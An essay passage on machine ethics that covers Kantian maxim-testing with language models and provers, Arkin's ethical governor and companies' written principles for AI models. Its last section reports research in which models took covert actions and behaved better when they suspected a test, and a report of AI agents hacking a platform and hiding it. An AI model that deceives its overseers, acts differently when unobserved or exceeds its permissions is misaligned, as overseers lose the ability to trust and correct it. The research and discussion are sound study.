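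The earlier ethical systems still relied on rules that people supplied. In *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (2024), GPT-3.5 translated moral principles and facts into the programming language Prolog, but the researchers had already written rules for each kind of moral violation.

Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, gave the language model a larger role. Each of their 103 cases has premises, a conclusion and an explanation of why the conclusion follows. The model translates these into logic, and Isabelle tries to prove the conclusion. If the proof fails, the model is given the faulty step and revises the explanation, up to three times. They tried four logics, including the one Singh built on. The best combination, GPT-4o with a simple deontic logic, ended with a valid proof in 80 of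 the 103 cases (77.67%).

In one case, a patient severely confused by a fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life. The premises are that we should respect people's autonomy and that promoting their well-being is good. The conclusion to prove is that we ought to treat him. When the proof failed in Singh's base logic, GPT-4o added that the obligation to provide life-saving treatment "takes precedence" when a refusal is not autonomous.

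Most people would agree, but the Andersons had gone to ethicists for this kind of judgement, whereas the model supplied it because the proof needed it. If the conclusion had been that we should leave the patient alone, the model might have added that a refusal always settles the matter, and Isabelle would have accepted that proof too. Farjami and colleagues did not assess whether the added premises were the ones a person would find most natural. Newer models would probably complete more of the proofs, but that would not resolve this worry. The danger is greater with Kant's test, because a model could keep rewriting a maxim until it passes, as John Doe did.

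A system can avoid that danger by having the model describe the case before anyone has proposed a verdict. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) did something like this at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. A language model picked out moral dilemmas from four classic works of literature and encoded each as a set of facts and two competing duties. A logic solver then checked that the character could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The solver can always finish this check because the encoding uses only true-or-false variables. But it can confirm only that the duties conflict as encoded, so a reader has to judge whether the character in the novel had those duties.

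They used the dilemmas to train a smaller model to argue from several ethical theories, including Kant's, and the model itself judged which arguments were better. After training, swapping the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of difficult cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it sided with whoever was telling the story almost as often as before. Kant had a more demanding kind of consistency in mind, but these results are some evidence that a model can become more consistent without its moral judgement improving.

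None of these systems contains the universal-law test. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports another experiment, in which a language model criticised and revised its answers using a short Kantian "constitution" that describes moral norms as rules everyone could consistently adopt. This method needs no formal maxim, but it also produces no proof that anyone could check.

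A more promising use of language models would be to have several of them write the maxim for the same plan, without telling them what verdict anyone hoped for, and run the test on every version. If the verdicts agreed, the wording would matter less. The verdicts on Singh's drone might well differ, depending on whether a model had mentioned the hospital, and a person would then have to decide whether the maxim should mention the hospital.

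## Whether principles can govern a machine that is not a moral agent

People can use a language model to write maxims and Isabelle to check them without believing that the model understands duty or that Isabelle respects the moral law. Many researchers therefore set aside the question of whether machines can be responsible moral agents, and ask only for machines whose conduct conforms to moral principles. If that is a sensible goal, a Kantian who denies that any machine could be free may still have a use for Kant's principles when building one.

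### Acting as if

Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, described the task as getting artificial agents "to act as if they were moral agents". They disagreed about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, but agreed that nobody has to settle this before working on how to make autonomous machines behave acceptably.

Allen and colleagues granted that an autonomous system that unknowingly causes harm may be no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire. But they saw a difference from ordinary product safety. Hundreds of engineers may work on the parts of a complex system, and none of them may be able to predict how the whole will respond to something new. The system therefore has to detect possible harm for itself. Allen experienced a mild case of the problem when he drove from Texas to California and didn't use a certain credit card until he was nearly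 there. A computer flagged the purchase as suspicious and blocked the card, and he had to phone a person to sort it out. A similar mistake by a system that approves operations could kill someone.

Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* draws the line between safety and ethics where Moor drew the line between implicit and explicit agents. One of its explicit agents is a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, because its program is meant to maximise happiness. The car makes a crude moral judgement without needing consciousness. It acts as if it were a simple utilitarian. Acting "as if" it were a moral agent therefore guarantees little, because somebody still has to decide which sort of moral agent the machine should resemble.

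Allen, Varner and Zinser's Moral Turing Test was meant to show whether a machine had succeeded. A test based on conversation favours a machine that talks well, so they also considered a version based on conduct. The interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with all identifying details removed. If the interrogator picks out the machine more often than chance, the machine fails.

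They saw that this might set too low a standard. Suppose officials take one in every hundred bribes they are offered. A machine that did the same would pass, while a machine that never took a bribe might fail because its clean record would reveal that it was a machine. They therefore considered asking whether the machine or the official had behaved worse. That removes the penalty for being better than people, but a machine could still pass by being no worse than a mediocre official.

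In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults pairs of moral evaluations, one written by people and one by the language model GPT-4. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as better in almost every respect, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. When the researchers then asked which ones came from a computer, the participants did better than chance. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because its answers were too good. Both results concern only GPT-4's writing, however, and people who write well about morality don't always act morally.

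Even with better judges, the test could also pass a machine that behaves well in every case the interrogator sees and does something terrible in the next. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016) that imitation is the wrong thing to measure, partly because measuring it rewards deception. They wanted engineers to build systems whose reasoning other people can verify.

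### Morality without a mind

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders thought that the words "as if" were unnecessary. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argued that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They called this "mind-less morality". Whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features that an observer has chosen to consider. At that level, an agent must have

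- interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- autonomy: it can also change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

The observer then sets a threshold on the observed features. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any of them violates it.

A hypothetical hospital pump gives painkillers and adjusts its own rules as it learns how patients respond. If the observed feature is the hourly dose and the threshold is 10 milligrams, the pump is good under this definition as long as it never exceeds 10. A pump that gives 11 once and a pump that gives 500 every night are both evil, though a more elaborate threshold could distinguish them. A worse problem is that a pump that keeps to the dose is good even if it drugs patients against their will, because consent is not an observed feature.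 Applying the definition requires no theory of the mind, but people make all the ethical judgments when they choose the features and the threshold.

The approach is useful because it lets us say that a company acted wrongly even when we cannot find an employee who did, and because it covers animals too. The usual objection is that it separates moral standards from accountability, which belong to a single concept. According to *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, anything that is subject to moral standards is accountable for its behaviour under them. Floridi and Sanders could answer that they are proposing a new concept because the old one does not suit machines. They are free to do so, but patients will still want to know who is accountable if the pump does wrong and cannot answer for it.

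*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* replies to Floridi and Sanders by comparing what a user sees with what a designer sees. To the user, the pump may seem to make its own decisions, but the designer can see the table of instructions that controls it. If the pump cannot modify this table, it is not a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility for what it does. In the harder case, where the pump can rewrite the whole table, the paper concludes that the designer still has a strong moral responsibility.

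This seems right. A man who lets a dog of unknown temper off its lead in a playground can't excuse himself by saying he had no idea it would bite. But his fault is letting the dog loose, which may be less serious than biting a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes backward-looking responsibility, which concerns who was at fault and whom to punish, from forward-looking responsibility, which concerns who has which duties. Forward-looking responsibility is easier to settle for machines. A law can require the pump's makers to monitor it, compensate patients and fix the defect, even if nobody was careless enough to deserve punishment.

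Brey (2014) suggests calling technological artefacts "moral factors" in the arrangements they belong to, rather than moral agents. The term is useful in practice because people are unlikely to blame a "factor" instead of those who installed it.

### A nation of devils

Kant himself accounted for conduct that conforms to principle without the right motive. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he divided duties into those of right, which belong to law, and those of virtue, which belong to ethics. The law may compel people to perform duties of right, which require only the outward act. A shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price because it is good for business has done everything the law can require of him. An act is right in this sense if it can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law, whatever the agent's reason for doing it.

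Kant took this idea furthest in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he claimed that even a nation of devils could set up a just state, provided they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws that protect him but would secretly like to exempt himself from them. Kant's solution is to arrange their institutions so that their selfish aims hold one another in check, and they behave in public just as they would if they had no bad intentions.

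This is close to what Allen and colleagues wanted, and it suggests that a machine could be a law-abiding member of society without being morally good. But the devils obey because they understand that they will be punished if they don't, and they care about that. A machine may not care about punishment, so its makers have to restrain it some other way. A devil will also cheat when he is sure that nobody can catch him, so the arrangement depends on good policing.

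The law also demands less than morality does. Kant treated helping others as a duty of virtue, which nobody may enforce. A robot that followed only Kant's duties of right, which can be enforced, could therefore leave a child to drown. Some legal systems require people to attempt an easy rescue, and engineers could give robots such a rule anywhere, but it would go beyond what Kant thought the law could demand.

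### Wright's rightful machines

In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, the philosopher Ava Thomas Wright applies Kant's account of law to machines. She calls an autonomous machine "rightful" if it respects the authority of legitimate law. She starts from Kant's claim that even people who tried to act perfectly ethically would disagree about their rights. Each would be entitled to do what seemed right to him, and nobody would have the standing to settle the dispute. Settling it requires a public authority, and Kant thought that anyone who overrides that authority's decision with private ethical judgement does wrong. The argument is, if anything, stronger for machines than for people, because a company that gives its machines its own ethics imposes its opinion wherever it sells them.

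The difficulty is that laws conflict. In Wright's simplest example, one traffic law requires drivers to stop at stop signs and another forbids them to stop in front of military bases. The two conflict when a local agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Kant wrote that a collision of duties is "not even conceivable", but the driver at that sign plainly faces one. Wright therefore reads Kant as demanding that the laws a state enforces *ought* to be consistent, so when two conflict, somebody has to change one or say which takes priority.

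Standard deontic logic can't describe the driver's position, because it has an axiom that rules out conflicting obligations. Removing the axiom makes things worse:

1. The driver ought to stop.
2. The driver ought not to stop.
3. So the driver ought both to stop and not to stop.
4. A contradiction implies anything, including that the driver rams the gate.
5. Whatever follows from something obligatory is obligatory too, so the driver ought to ram the gate.

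Logicians have found ways to block this inference by weakening one of its steps. Wright objects that the weakened logics avoid the conflict without removing it from the law. The driver no longer has a duty to ram the gate, but still has two duties that nobody could fulfil together.

Her main example of a better method comes from the legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón. One statute requires the punishment of anyone who intentionally kills, another forbids punishing minors, and a minor has intentionally killed someone. Wright gives each rule a way out:

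- Punish killers, unless this rule is qualified.
- Do not punish minors, unless this rule is qualified.

She then uses answer set programming, a kind of logic programming that finds every consistent set of conclusions that the facts and rules support, and gets three such sets.

| "Punish killers" | "Do not punish minors" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| qualified | qualified | no ruling |
| qualified | applies | the minor goes unpunished |
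| applies | qualified | the court punishes the minor |

The first row is consistent, and a cautious reasoner might prefer it, but it leaves the case undecided. For Kant, the purpose of law is to decide such cases. Wright therefore requires every acceptable set to contain a ruling, which removes the first row. The law must then adopt exactly one of the other two rows, each of which shows which rule the law would have to set aside.

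The logic doesn't determine which of them applies. In Wright's other example, a shooting is murder under one rule and permissible self-defence under another, and the program again finds two answers. Criminal law resolved this conflict long ago in favour of self-defence. Once she writes that exception into the rule against murder, the program finds only one answer. For the minor who killed, a legislature or court would first have to resolve the conflict.

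Kant would have approved of leaving the decision to the authorities, but a driverless car at the stop sign can't wait for a court. The method would be more useful before the car goes on the road. Engineers could run the traffic laws through the program, list the conflicts it finds, and ask the authorities to resolve them. The program would find conflicts only in situations that somebody had thought to describe, since Wright supplies the facts by hand, including that the person who fired had been attacked and had tried to retreat. The requirement of a ruling should apply only where there is a dispute to settle. As written, it leaves the program with no answer about an act that no rule mentions, such as shaking hands.

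A deeper problem is that Wright, following Kant, limits the machine's obedience to legitimate law, but Wright's program is not designed to distinguish legitimate laws from illegitimate ones. An unwise or even unjust law may still bind, but a law that violates fundamental rights imposes no duty to obey it. If a government passed illegitimate laws, the program would make them consistent and precise, and a machine without other safeguards would carry them out.

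### Constrained but not accountable

Sanwoolu (2025) draws a similar distinction within ethics, using the example of a child who tells the truth because a parent has forbidden lying, without understanding why lying is wrong. The child's conduct accords with the principle even though she is not yet a moral agent in Kant's sense. Sanwoolu thinks the same could be true of AI systems, which we can regard as "morally constrained" without holding them "morally accountable".

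Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argued in 2017 that deontological standards do not apply to robots, because only moral agents can be subject to them. If they are right, it is hard to see what would be wrong with a hospital robot killing one patient and using his organs to save five. Sanwoolu accepts that robots are not moral agents but denies that this makes deontological principles inappropriate for their design.

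The example of the child gives this only limited support, because we expect her to become a moral agent. A better defence is that the prohibition protects the patient, and that the hospital's managers are moral agents even if the robot is not. If the managers may not kill the patient for his organs, they may not send a machine to do it. Kantian principles can therefore constrain the robot through the duties of the people who build and use it, who remain responsible for what it does.

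It is less clear that a machine could apply the universal-law test by itself. Sanwoolu thinks transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, can do something equivalent to Kant's practical judgement, because they interpret each word in its context. For example, they can distinguish the meanings of "lies" in "Speak no lies" and "He lies down". But distinguishing two senses of a word is very different from judging which facts belong in a maxim.

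Sanwoolu told Google's model Gemini that a man called Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, then asked for Harry's maxim and whether it could be a universal law. In Gemini's first maxim, Harry used the oven "even though it wastes energy and resources", and the maxim failed the test. Asked for others, Gemini suggested that Harry could not afford a better oven, in which case the verdict depended on the framing. It also suggested that he would use this oven just once while working towards something more sustainable, in which case he would probably pass. Harry's action was the same each time, but Sanwoolu had not said what Harry could afford or planned to do, so Gemini had to invent his maxim, and its verdict depended on which maxim it invented.

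As Sanwoolu himself points out, Gemini also rejected maxims because of their bad results, such as using up resources, whereas Kant looked for a contradiction in the will. The trial dates from 2024, and a newer model might well avoid that error, but it would have no access to Harry's real maxim either.

### Checking the plan from outside

If a machine has no conscience, its designers can put the principles in a separate component that checks the planner's proposals. The planner can then pursue a single goal, like Wiener's bottle factory, as long as its proposals must pass the check.

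Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello described a strict version in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006). People choose an ethical code and write it in deontic logic. The robot may do only what it can prove to be permissible under that code, and it must do what the code makes obligatory, as far as conflicts allow. Someone should also be able to translate the proofs into ordinary English. If the robot can't reach a verdict, it pauses and consults its human overseers.

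Bringsjord and his colleagues imagined a hospital in 2020 with two robots working overnight in intensive care. One looked after a patient on life support who was expected to recover, and the other after a patient whose severe pain needed a very expensive drug. Under a harsh utilitarian code, the first robot would disconnect its patient to provide organs for five others, and the second would delay the drug to save money. The researchers formalized this code and better ones, then used a theorem prover called Athena to derive what would happen under each. This showed that a computer could do the reasoning in a small case that people had fully described. There was no physical robot, and the method does not help people choose the code.

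The rule about consulting people has the same drawback as Olson's rule of forbidding whatever the logic can't prove permissible, which is that stopping is not always safe. The designers, not the prover, would have to make the ethical decision about what an intensive-care robot keeps doing while it waits.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor" for military robots, named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. When the robot's control system proposes a lethal action, the governor checks that neither the laws of war nor the rules of engagement forbid it and that the robot's orders require it. If the action passes, the governor estimates the harm to civilians and their property and looks for a weapon and firing position that keep that harm acceptable. If it finds none, the robot does not fire.

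Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor in computer simulations. In one, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The governor blocks the attack, just as American forces held their fire in a similar case in Afghanistan in 2006. In another, it allows an attack in an area where the orders permit one, but limits the choice of weapon to protect nearby buildings.

A further component, the ethical adaptor, compares the damage an attack did with the estimate. If the damage was worse, the adaptor raises a number that Arkin called guilt. As the number passes set thresholds, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. The number involves no remorse, and Sparrow would say that guilt is remorse. But the adaptor can only make the constraints more restrictive, as Formosa and Ryan mention. This is useful because a wrong adjustment will make the robot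 fire too seldom rather than too often.

The governor evaluates the description it receives, as did Winfield's robots, whose programmers had marked the dangerous hole for them. In the simulation, its data already included the cemetery's location and identified the people there as fighters. In a real war, it would approve an attack on a farmer with a rifle if another part of the robot had labelled him a fighter. Arkin's design also required a human operator to accept responsibility before a mission. That addresses who answers for the robot's actions, but an operator who cannot check the labels is accepting responsibility for something he can hardly control.

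### Written principles for language models

Developers now govern language models partly by training them on principles written in ordinary language. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI has a Model Spec. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models on 14 September 2026.

Microsoft's draft is the most law-like of these. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes red lines that neither users nor the businesses deploying a model can override. The models may not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, deceive people to escape oversight, or resist correction or shutdown by authorised people. They must stay within their assigned task, and any AI system they delegate work to must follow at least the same limits. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*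 (2026), a model that breaks the code counts as having failed, a rule meant to stop models from taking dangerous steps to finish a task. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said the matter had become urgent after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the platform Hugging Face in July and sometimes tried to hide what they had done.

The draft avoids one of the faults in Asimov's laws. Because only authorised people can order a shutdown, bullies in the street could not make one of these models take itself apart. But it still faces Arvan's problem of strict and loose readings. One red line forbids writing exploit code, which takes advantage of a flaw in a computer system. A hospital's security engineer may need such code to test whether a flaw in the hospital's system is dangerous. A strict reading of the rule would stop the model from helping her, but a looser one would encourage attackers to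 say that they work for hospitals.

Microsoft also states that its AI is "not conscious" and rejects rights or legal personhood for models. Its code is an unusually clear attempt to govern by principle something that its makers insist is not a person. As BNN Bloomberg notes, Anthropic's constitution says the company is "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude could have moral status. Much of the version published in January 2026 explains Anthropic's reasons, and apart from a few absolute prohibitions, the company generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules. In Kant's terms, Microsoft has written something like public law, and Anthropic something closer to a moral education, though neither company could show that its models act from duty.

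Some developers now use written principles to train models, whereas the early writers assumed that a programmer would write rules and the machine would carry them out. In a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a set of principles, as in the experiment with a Kantian constitution, and the developers train it on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its preferences supply the reward for further training. OpenAI has trained models to recall the relevant parts of its specification and reason about them before they answer.

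Developers don't have to define "harm" for such a model, which was the problem that made most attempts to program Asimov's laws fail. But they lose the assurance of a hand-coded rule. Arkin's governor had to run its check every time, whereas training a model on a principle only makes some answers more likely than others. Developers also run separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and these are closer to Arkin's design. Developers can find out what the model itself has learned from the written principles only by testing its behavior.

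Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran such a test in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained two OpenAI models on about a page of principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. Across a wide range of test situations, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. However, the trained models' reasoning also mentioned more often that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert action. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when there is no sign of a test, just as Kant's nation of devils would obey the law only while it could be enforced against them.

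In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues looked for faults in the principles themselves. They generated a very large number of requests that set two legitimate values against each other, and gave them to twelve models from four companies. The models' answers differed significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed sharply were 5 to 13 times as likely as others to produce frequent violations of the company's own specification. The specification often contained conflicting principles or did not say how to apply them. The researchers used three other language models to judge compliance, and these judges agreed only moderately, so it may be unclear what compliance would be for some requests.

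Microsoft's code has not yet been tested in this way. The company asked for public comments over six weeks and plans to use a revised version of the code to guide development from 2027.

Zhang and colleagues found conflicts of the kind that Wright wants lawmakers to expose and resolve. A company can resolve them in the text of its principles by writing in an exception, much as Wright did for self-defence. Adding an exception to her program changes its answer the next time it runs. A company that amends its principles, however, has to retrain the model on them, or at least give it the new wording, and then test whether the model's conduct has changed.
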